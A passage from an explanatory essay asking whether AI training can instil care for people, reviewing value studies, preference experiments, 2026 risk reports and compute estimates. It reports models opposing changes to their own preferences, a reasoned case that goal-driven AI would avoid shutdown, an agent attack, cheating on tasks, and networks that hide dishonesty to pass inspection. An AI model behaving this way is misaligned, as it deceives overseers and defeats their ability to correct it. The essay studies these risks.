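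The study counted any consideration about what is good or right as a value if it seemed to influence an answer. For example, if a user complained that a job did not suit them, Claude's suggestion to reshape the role counted as "personal agency", while a suggestion to use the job to learn new skills counted as "professional growth". Human reviewers who checked the method agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

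The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Transparency, clarity and thoroughness came next. Most of these describe a good employee and have little to do with caring about anybody. Values such as child safety and patient wellbeing appeared much less often, which is natural when people mostly want help with their work.

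Many values belonged to particular subjects. To find them, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together ($O$) with how often they would do so if they were unrelated ($E$):

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_{\text{value}})(1-p_{\text{task}})}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of the total that the value or the task makes up. Say that 200 out of 10,000 conversations are about relationships and that "healthy boundaries" comes up in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide twice. If they coincide 30 times, $r$ is about 20, far above the 4.33 that Huang and colleagues required after allowing for the number of comparisons they made. "Healthy boundaries" did turn out to go with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" with questions about controversial events.

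A person's values are easiest to see when acting on them means giving something up, and the nearest equivalent here is a conversation in which Claude opposed the user. Claude supported the values users expressed far more often than it resisted them. It resisted strongly in 3.0% of the conversations, about 9,000, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit material. In those conversations, users tended to express values like "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and Claude responded with ones like "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention". It also stated its values more openly when it disagreed.

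Those 9,000 refusals are better evidence than polite cover letters, because a model that only wanted to please the user would have given in. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the refusals don't show whether Claude cares about the possible victims or has only learned to refuse what its developer would want refused.

The count of refusals also doesn't include the times Claude should have refused but didn't. In a few conversations, Claude displayed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 for each value. Huang and colleagues suspected that some of these users had found ways around the model's training, and passed the cases on to Anthropic's safety teams. They could have missed even rarer failures because, to protect privacy, they discarded anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which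 made their large sample less useful for finding such failures.

Using Claude to grade Claude is another weakness, because a model trained to be helpful may be quick to identify helpfulness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations alone, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about people.

### Choosing between two worlds

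In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two situations they would prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of situations, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

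The study tested whether the models' answers were consistent with one another. If a model prefers the parrot to a bicycle and the bicycle to a piano, but the piano to the parrot, its choices form a circle and no ranking can describe them. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce such a circle in one out of four sets of three options, on average. The largest models produced one in fewer than 1% of sets.

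Mazeika and colleagues then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model seems to prefer it. To allow for some inconsistency, they drew each utility from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. If one outcome's mean is higher than another's by $d$, and their variances add up to $s^2$, the model should prefer the first outcome with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, that probability is about 84%. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices, and the predictions were better for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

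Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Even if they are right, the values need not be human ones. Tests of consistency can't establish that they are, because a machine that cares only about paper clips would pass every test and many kind people would fail at least one.

What they found about content was mixed. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to having their own preferences changed. And GPT-4o seemed to value human lives unequally. To measure this, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

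$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives saved there. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and that $b$ is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, American lives. That is roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o. By the same method, the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

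### No preference

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot answer that two lives are worth the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the question about countries with two scales. The first had four answers, each favouring one country or the other, and the second added "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on the four-answer scale, but on the five-answer scale it chose "No preference" for every pair of the eleven countries, every time.

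Khan and colleagues think the ranking came from the design of the question rather than a deep bias in the model. They averaged the answers instead of fitting curves, so they did not repeat the whole calculation. Mazeika and colleagues had expected part of this result, writing that the same model might deny any such preference if asked outright.

The neutral answer could be the model's real view, with the forced ranking only an arbitrary way of breaking ties. Or it could be a polite answer that hides a preference, as when a landlord says he doesn't mind where his tenants come from but always lets to the same kind of person. Both experiments asked only for opinions, so they can't settle which explanation is right. That would require testing what the model does when it has only one ambulance to send.

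Khan and colleagues found similar instability. They asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models acted as recruiters and compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. When they had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating, their preferences shifted significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions.

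People's answers also depend on how a question is asked, and Khan and colleagues took several of their variations from research on human surveys. Unstable answers therefore do not prove that a model has no values, but they do mean that a developer should not treat one set of answers as a measure of what the model cares about. Someone who really holds a value may describe it differently from day to day, but should not drop it because the answer options are listed in a different order.

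### Test scores and incidents in 2026

The models in both studies mostly held conversations. By 2026, companies were also using models as agents, which carry out long tasks with computer tools and so have more opportunities to do harm. The developers' documents are the main first-hand record of how these models behave.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. It also said that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from another model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that it scored better than any earlier model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated situations. It was also much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or do things that are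 hard to undo. Anthropic had also expanded its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

The results were worse in tests of what the model would do for other people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the public version's extra safeguards. Of all the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate computer-security work but refused malicious requests least often. A person can have the same combination of traits, like a locksmith who would never break into a house himself but will teach anyone who asks how to do it.

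Anthropic also tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. That version did better than Opus 5. The underlying network can therefore plan such a campaign, and the model's good conduct depends on whatever the full safety training adds.

Some of what users take for a model's good character comes from safeguards outside the network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are two configurations of one model. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain dangerous tasks in fields such as biology and computer security. Someone who saw only Fable refuse those tasks could mistake the effect of the safeguards for the model's own values.

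Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gave Opus 5.5 an overall rating of "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a more confident rating, even though Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores so far. The Opus 5.5 rating depends partly on claims about the models, for instance that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It also depends on claims about containment, including that monitoring and restricted computer environments would probably stop a misaligned model from doing catastrophic damage.

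Only claims of the first kind are about values. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{containment fails} \mid \text{misaligned})$$

so a risk of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and nothing would stop it. It could also mean that the chance of misalignment is 20% and containment works 95% of the time. Someone looking for a second existence proof needs to know the first factor, and a low overall risk does not reveal it.

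Two of the limitations Anthropic lists are forms of the biscuit problem. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. They may also be misaligned in ways that appear only in certain circumstances and are harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking the report. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

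In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI reportedly decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Like the existence of cruel people, such events count against the budget claim but do not refute an existence claim. They are also a reason not to judge agents by how chatbots behave, because a chatbot discussing a cover letter has no opportunity to attack anyone.

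### What imitation explains

Many people conclude from this record that models trained on human writing have picked up much of human morality. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gave some of the evidence for that view in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. Pretraining gives a model human concepts, including goodness and badness, that its motives could be built from. Researchers who look inside models find some features that people can recognise. Developers have also not found it very hard to turn these networks into reasonable assistants.

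Carlsmith complained that some pessimists became more worried when a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023, which called itself Sydney, behaved very strangely, but did not become less worried when later chatbots behaved well. This is inconsistent with probability theory. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training produces alien motives, and expects strange behaviour with 80% probability if it does and 40% if it doesn't. Seeing strange behaviour should raise their probability of alien motives to 67%, and not seeing it should lower that probability to 25%.

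However, he did not think the matter was settled. In one published transcript, an OpenAI model deciding whether to cheat on a task filled its private reasoning with repeated phrases about illusions and marinade. The repetition makes it hard to feel sure that a human-like mind produced the text.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same good behaviour. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) The essay is a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who points out that nearly all the minds people have met, both human beings and language models, are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this but denies that it is much evidence about superintelligence.

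He starts from the fact that an AI which could found companies or invent new sciences would have to pick very unusual actions out of an enormous number of useless ones. He thinks only two explanations of how it finds them work in practice. The first is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. The second is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it.

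Byrnes argues that consequentialist programs are ruthless unless somebody takes special care to prevent it, because they search for any means that works. A program with the goal of making a person happy will include drugging them among its options. If someone tries to teach it that lying is bad, it will instead learn that getting caught lying is bad. People also pursue goals and plan ahead, but evolution gave them social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to give a machine the equivalent.

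Byrnes thinks language models avoid this problem because they get nearly all of their abilities from imitating people who are not ruthless. Human beings do not learn this way. A child who hears a word does not hear the commands she would have to send to her larynx to say it, whereas a language model that has predicted the next word only has to output it. People and language models are therefore decent for different reasons, and it is possible that neither reason would apply to a superintelligence.

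Byrnes thinks imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what people already know. In his view, if language models keep depending on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and some other design will. The other possibility is that developers find a way to make language models learn from consequences without limit. He expects the first but predicts ruthlessness in both cases, unless researchers invent something new.

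A reader objected that reinforcement learning is already a growing part of language model training, and that a model built on imitation might keep human goals as it learned to pursue them more effectively. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. He doubts that they could invent new sciences, as humanity has done since the Stone Age. If they could, he thinks some process would have to select new ideas by their results. Over the centuries, such learning would dilute whatever the models had taken from human writing.

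The dilution is easy to put in numbers. Let $x$ be the share of a model's behaviour that still comes from human text, and let each round of new learning replace a fraction $f$ of it. If $f$ is 1%, the share falls to 37% after a hundred rounds and below 1% after five hundred. Another reader suggested repeating the training in good character along the way. If that adds back an amount $g$ each time,

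$$x \rightarrow (1-f)\,x + g$$

and the share settles at $g/f$. With $g$ at half a percent, half of the human influence would last indefinitely. Byrnes answered that training in character works only because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. As a model moves away from that writing, the same lessons would do less, so $g$ would shrink along with $x$.

Someone else pointed out that evolution also selected for results, yet people became kind, partly because others judged them. They asked whether AI systems could judge each other in the same way. Byrnes replied that a clever and ruthless person who wanted only to have many grandchildren could copy every useful thing a kind person does. He argued that evolution did not produce such people because it couldn't build that desire into a brain, and because people plan too poorly to make full use of it. He thinks neither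 limit would protect an AI developer.

Byrnes's argument depends heavily on there being only two ways to do impressive things. A person who works hard to cure a disease and never considers robbing a bank to pay for it is a kind of consequentialist, and the text used to train language models describes many such people. The models might have learned their goals and scruples together. Byrnes has given reasons to doubt that this combination would last, but nobody has built the system he describes, which also makes his argument hard to refute with present evidence. When asked whether he would change his mind if models still behaved well once reinforcement learning dominated their training, he said that the effects of pretraining would first have to become negligible, and that using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining would not be enough.

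Byrnes grants that present methods can produce a system that is not ruthless, but he denies that they will still prevent ruthlessness in the systems that worry him most.

### How human the motives have to be

Both readings assume that it matters a great deal whether an AI's motives are like ours. Carlsmith questioned this in a talk responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that current techniques will produce AI with a complicated mix of strange drives, that the world such an AI would like best would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI would get what it wanted.

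Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but thinks disaster does not follow from it. In his view, the argument treats an AI as a future dictator of the universe, and a dictator with unlimited power would need almost perfect values. He would not trust a human in that position either. Developers could instead try to build AI that follows instructions safely and helps people handle the next steps. Such an AI might refuse an order it found abhorrent, as a conscientious objector does, without trying to stop anyone from retraining it or switching it off.

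He compares an AI with strange motives to a program that recognises pictures. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so slightly that people notice nothing, but the program classifies it as a school bus. The program is alien in that sense, but it can still be useful because most photographs are not like that one. Similarly, an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations. To predict a catastrophe, one must also assume that these include the situations that matter, and that the AI will respond to them by seizing power. However, a clever opponent can search for alterations that fool the program, and an AI that wanted power might search for an opportunity to seize it.

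Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term goal very persistently has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal, because it can do nothing for the goal afterwards. A safe design has to overcome this, and he does not claim that anyone has a complete solution. But he knows of no argument, comparable to the old one about dictators, that an AI must have exactly the right motives to accept correction.

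The human example is not much help on this question. People do not let others switch them off, and they strongly resist attempts to change what they care about. A machine that was like us in every respect would probably do the same, so a developer who fully copied human values into a machine could lose the ability to correct her mistakes.

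## The data, computing power and time that would be needed

Even if present methods can produce a machine that cares about people, doing so may take more data, computing power or time than developers have. Humans give some idea of how much is needed, since a child needs only limited experience and a brain does only limited computation.

### Thirty years of a brain's arithmetic

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating this. The one he trusted most starts from the brain's mechanisms. A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If handling one signal takes between one and a hundred arithmetic operations (FLOP), matching the brain takes roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP a second.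 Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is required at under 10%.

Thirty years last about $10^9$ seconds, so a life up to the age of thirty comes to

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP per second} \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI training, puts the largest known training run at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and would have paid for 500 such lives. (Unofficial guesses for some newer models are around $10^{27}$, or a thousand lives.)

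| Brain's FLOP per second | Thirty-year life | Lives per Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 50,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 500 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 5 |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | 0.0005 |

The computation in a thirty-year life is out of reach only under the estimate in the last row, which Carlsmith considers unlikely. Children show concern for others long before they are thirty, and stopping at the age of five would take a sixth of the computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 does very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. If the chips spent 40% of their time on useful work, the data centre could do the computation in a thirty-year life in about half an hour.

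This estimate makes the computation in a human life look small, but it counts only what a brain does while it learns. A network might need far more operations to learn the same things. Carlsmith warns that training a system takes much more computation than running it. For example, one program needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture but took a billion times as many to train. A computer also needs enough memory, and has to move data fast enough to keep its chips busy.

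In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra used Carlsmith's work to estimate the computing power needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based one of her estimates on a human life up to age 32. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she settled on about $10^{28}$ FLOP for this estimate, ten thousand times the simple product above, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. That is about as much computation as twenty training runs of Grok 4. It would be expensive, but companies could plausibly pay for it within a few years.

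### Rerunning evolution

A newborn brain already contains the results of a very long search by evolution. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* therefore treats the computing power needed to find the right genome separately from the computing power used in one lifetime, and notes that finding the genome might take far more.

Cotra estimated what it would cost to repeat the search. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time since the first neurons appeared, and that the average one had a brain like a nematode's, a tiny worm that gets by on about $10^4$ FLOP a second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds, a little more than 300 million years, that makes

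$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

or 200 trillion Grok 4 runs. The data centre that simulates a human life in half an hour would need about five trillion years.

Several people have tried to improve on this figure. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt made a draft estimate of how many operations the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun could have supported if everything had been as efficient as a human brain or a human body. Their upper limits were $6 \times 10^{40}$ and $2 \times 10^{40}$, which hardly changed the result. Others pointed out that Cotra had counted the animals' neurons but not their surroundings. If simulating a worm's surroundings took about $10^{11}$ FLOP a second, which a modest graphics card can do, the total would rise to $10^{48}$.

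A developer who only wanted human social instincts could try to skip most of this history. If she somehow started with the first members of our species and simulated 300,000 years with a million people alive at a time, she would still need $10^{34}$ FLOP, or twenty million Grok 4 runs. And since the Earth's history may have been unusually lucky, she might not get kind people at the end.

Waiting for better computers does not help much either. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, and at that rate a single training run would reach $10^{41}$ FLOP about twenty years after Grok 4. But most of that growth comes from rising spending, which can't continue for that long. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. With a fixed budget, reaching $10^{41}$ FLOP would take more than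 eighty years, even if chips kept improving at that rate.

### Searching for a design or writing it down

According to *Bio Anchors*, an online summary of the debate over Cotra's report, Yudkowsky thought the right comparison for training lay between evolution and a human childhood. That range runs from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$ floating-point operations, and how many a developer needs depends mostly on how much of evolution she has to repeat.

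Suppose she has designed a network that would come to care about people if it were not for twenty details, each of which she could set in either of two ways. She can test a design only by putting a network through a whole life. If the network cares when all twenty settings are right, and gives no useful hint otherwise, she may have to try every combination:

$$2^{20} \times 10^{24} \approx 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

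That is as much computing power as 2,000 Grok 4 runs. But if each wrong setting has its own visible effect, she can correct them one by one, and 21 lives are enough. Those lives use about 4% of the computing power of one Grok 4 run.

Turing was counting on this advantage when he expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution. But twenty details is optimistic. Byrnes guessed that the brain's innate rewards would fill thousands of lines of code, and Yudkowsky roughly estimated that all of the brain's wiring instructions would take up 7.5 MB. Someone who understood what those instructions did could write down the useful ones and would need computing power only for the lives. Someone without that understanding could not find them by trial and error on any computer that anyone is likely to build.

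A cheaper way may be to train a network to imitate what people do in the enormous amount of text they have written, since people already have the products of evolution. This would require neither searching nor understanding. The experiments on language models suggest that developers can get a lot of decent conduct this way. A run like Grok 4's already includes learning from that text, so getting the products of evolution this way would add nothing to its cost. But Byrnes's objection still applies, because imitation might pass on the conduct without whatever keeps it in place when a machine goes on learning.

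### How long it takes to judge a lesson

Most of Cotra's estimates did not come from evolution or from a human life. They came from asking how much training a network as capable as a brain would need if it learned the way networks learned in 2020. Her formula was

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of operations the network does for each second of experience and $P$ is its number of parameters. The last factor, $K P^{\alpha}$, is the number of lessons it needs. She called $H$ the horizon, and it measures how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse.

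Her central values were $10^{16}$ for $F$ and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ for $P$, and in a worked example elsewhere in her report she used $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. With these values the network needs about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ lessons, and the total depends on the horizon.

| Time needed to judge a lesson | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| One second | $6 \times 10^{30}$ |
| One hour | $2 \times 10^{34}$ |
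| One year | $2 \times 10^{38}$ |

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it is a particular problem for values. A developer can tell within seconds whether a network has been rude, but she might have to watch it for years to find out whether it would stay loyal to a friend who could no longer do anything for it. Taken at face value, the formula would then give a figure of $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP or more for training in values. That is much less than rerunning evolution would take, but about 400 billion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

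Cotra lists several ways around this, one of which is approval. She writes that small children mostly do what pleases adults at the moment, but adults can choose to approve of things like tooth-brushing, which benefit them only much later. Parents can then teach in a minute a lesson that would otherwise take decades. Much of moral education probably works this way, and developers do the same when they reward a model for a considerate answer. But this also brings back the biscuit problem, because a child who learns to please adults may not have learned to care about their teeth.

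Another possibility is that the slow lessons are few. Suppose 9,999 out of every 10,000 things a network has to learn take a second to judge, and the remaining one takes a day. The average horizon is then

$$0.9999 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times 86{,}400 \approx 9.6 \text{ seconds}$$

so the training costs about ten times as much as with one-second lessons, not 86,400 times. If caring about people is a simple thing to learn for someone who already understands people, it might be one of these few slow lessons. Nobody knows whether it is that simple.

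The whole table is also out of date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Alexander uses a later figure of about three times. Six years at that rate would cut the one-second row by a factor of 730, to about $9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or eighteen Grok 4 runs. But researchers measured this progress by what models can do, and a method that teaches a network programming with a third of the computation may not reduce the computation needed to teach it kindness.

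### What a child hears

A thirty-year life contains only about $10^9$ one-second training examples, and Cotra's formula requires 650,000 times as many. People learn from fewer examples than that, so they either learn in a better way or are born with much of what they would otherwise have to learn.

The same gap appears in language. People speak at about 2.5 words a second in conversation. If a child hears three hours of talk a day, which is a guess, that comes to 27,000 words a day and about 100 million by age ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of reading. Even the small models that Tice and colleagues built for their experiment with stories about AI were trained on more than 500 billion tokens.

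People also need far less practice than AI programs to learn some games. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft take a few years to reach that level, while the program AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years. OpenAI's program for another game, DOTA, needed the equivalent of 7,000 years.

Cotra thinks that people learn so quickly because natural selection improved how animals learn over hundreds of millions of generations. Gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every example, whereas a person can reason about what a single surprising event means. In 2020 she thought it fairly unlikely that researchers would design an equally efficient learning rule by hand. She expected that training would have to produce one inside a network. That would make the long horizons necessary, because it takes a long time to see whether an animal has become a better learner.

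In learning values, what matters most is how well a learner generalizes from a few examples. A child who has been told off for taking a biscuit may understand that taking a friend's toy is also wrong. If networks need thousands of times as much experience to draw such conclusions, developers have to supply many of the cases in advance, and they will miss some. The experiments with language models give mixed evidence. Models trained on thousands of examples of bad advice about cars also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, and training on a modest amount of ethical advice to other people improved how a model behaved when it was tempted itself. But those models had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they were not learning from as little as a child does.

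Language learning is in some ways a poor stand-in for moral learning. Every sentence a child hears is an example of correct or nearly correct speech, and the next word always shows whether the child's guess was right. Moral lessons don't come with such a clear answer, and a child often sees someone lie and get away with it. What a child says is also weaker evidence of moral learning than of language learning, because a child who can recite every rule about stealing may have learned only what other people disapprove of.

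A model's training text contains plenty of information about what people value. GPT-3's training text must have described more thefts, apologies and acts of kindness than any child will witness. But a model gets much less experience than a child does of its own actions affecting somebody it depends on and will meet again.

### How much correction a child gets

Suppose parents correct a child's conduct ten times a day between the ages of two and twelve. That makes 36,500 corrections. If each one says only "good" or "bad", it carries at most one bit, so all of them together carry

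$$36{,}500 \text{ bits} \div 8 \approx 4.6 \text{ kilobytes}$$

which is about two pages of text. Changing the guess to a hundred corrections a day would give twenty pages. This is the limit that Turing noticed when he wrote that a teacher needs language as well as rewards and punishments.

So correction alone can't explain much of what an adult values. The rest has to come from parents' explanations, from watching other people, or from what the child is born with. The child's own reward function produces far more signals than the parents do, over a million in ten years if it responds 300 times a day.

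Developers can easily match the number of corrections that parents give. Anthropic's researchers used about 10,000 examples when they first tried to train a model not to blackmail, and Baines and colleagues used 8,192 to teach a model to assign ships' crews. Matching the quality of the corrections is harder. In the crew experiment, 164 contrary examples were enough to displace the charter that the model had read about. A company that trains an agent on ten million tasks and mistakenly rewards cheating on one in a thousand will have rewarded cheating 10,000 times. The cost of checking rewards carefully enough to prevent this may matter more than the cost of computing.

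### A childhood in real time

If human teachers talk to a machine at normal speed, five years of upbringing take five years. Few companies would wait that long, because on the present trend other developers would by then be doing training runs about 3,000 times larger.

A network can gain experience much faster than that when no people are involved. Cotra concluded that a model whose lessons each last for years would have to train at this faster pace, so interaction with people could make up only a tiny part of its experience. Other AI systems could take the role of parents, as they already do when one model grades another, but someone would first have to give those systems good values.

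Developers can save time in a way that families can't, by giving different experiences to many copies of a network at once. Gradient descent can combine what $n$ copies learned by averaging the changes that each of them calls for:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

A developer can have a thousand copies of a network each meet a different person in one afternoon, then train a single network on all of their experience. It is unclear whether this would work for a machine that learned more like a brain, since nobody knows how to merge the memories of separate people. Running more copies also doesn't save time when lessons depend on each other. For example, a developer can't find out in an afternoon whether a network will keep a promise for a year.

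### Attempts that can fail

Human parents raise a few children each, and the results vary. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this variety as a bad sign. As an engineering method for producing one particular outcome, natural selection would have done poorly, because engineers want the same result every time. Society has coped with the failures because a cruel person is about as strong and clever as everyone else.

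Yudkowsky and Soares expect that getting an AI to want the right things would be more solvable with many decades of work and unlimited retries, but they deny that anyone will have either.

Repeating a training run until it produces a caring network looks affordable if 1% of runs succeed and each takes no more computing than a human life. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of intelligent alien species cared about outsiders like us. At the same rate, a developer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of at least one caring network. With one life's worth of computing per run, that is $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than Grok 4 took. But Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is much less likely to appear in an AI than in an alien society, so they would reject the 1% figure for training runs. Each run may also need far more than a life's worth of computing,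 and a developer could afford very few runs the size of Grok 4's. Tice and colleagues could not pay to repeat any of their runs, although each took only around $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a fiftieth of a life's worth.

The harder part of their objection is that practice on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Let $p$ be the chance that the first attempt fails, and suppose that each failure teaches developers enough to halve it. Let $q$ be the chance that a system powerful enough to be dangerous goes wrong in some new way that no weaker system ever showed. After $k$ survivable failures, the chance that the dangerous system fails is

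$$q + (1-q)\,\frac{p}{2^k}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, the second term is under 2%. If $q$ is 10%, the total is still about 11%, and another hundred failures would hardly reduce it. People who expect smooth progress, such as Garriga-Alonso, think $q$ is small, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is large. Nobody can measure $q$ by counting failures in weak systems, because $q$ excludes those failures.

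Optimists reply that developers have powers over a network that no parent has over a child. They can read every parameter, run the same network through thousands of situations from an identical starting point, and go back to an earlier version when something goes wrong. If a network steals once in a thousand opportunities, a developer who gives it 3,000 opportunities has a 95% chance of catching it. Researchers have also found components inside models that strongly affect whether they misbehave, and have repaired one badly behaved model with 200 harmless examples.

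These advantages make the human record less discouraging. If parents could do all this, far fewer children would grow up cruel. But the tests work only if the network behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a network that can be repaired with 200 examples can presumably be damaged with about as many. Copying a network also copies its mistakes, and a company may run a million copies before it notices anything wrong, whereas a cruel child is only one person.

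The value of inspection depends on its accuracy. Take the method that yields "don't steal" in one run out of fifty and "don't get caught stealing" in the rest, and suppose that honest networks always pass the developer's inspection.

| Share of dishonest networks caught | Dishonest networks that pass, out of 49 | Chance that a network that passes is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.9 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.49 | 67% |
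| 99.9% | 0.049 | 95% |

Fifty training runs of one lifetime each would cost a tenth as much as a Grok 4 run, so a company could pay for them today. But it could not yet be confident that an inspection would catch 99.9% of dishonest networks that behave well whenever they think someone is watching. If the developer trains the networks until they pass, the inspection becomes less reliable, because gradient descent can make a network pass by either removing its dishonesty or hiding it.
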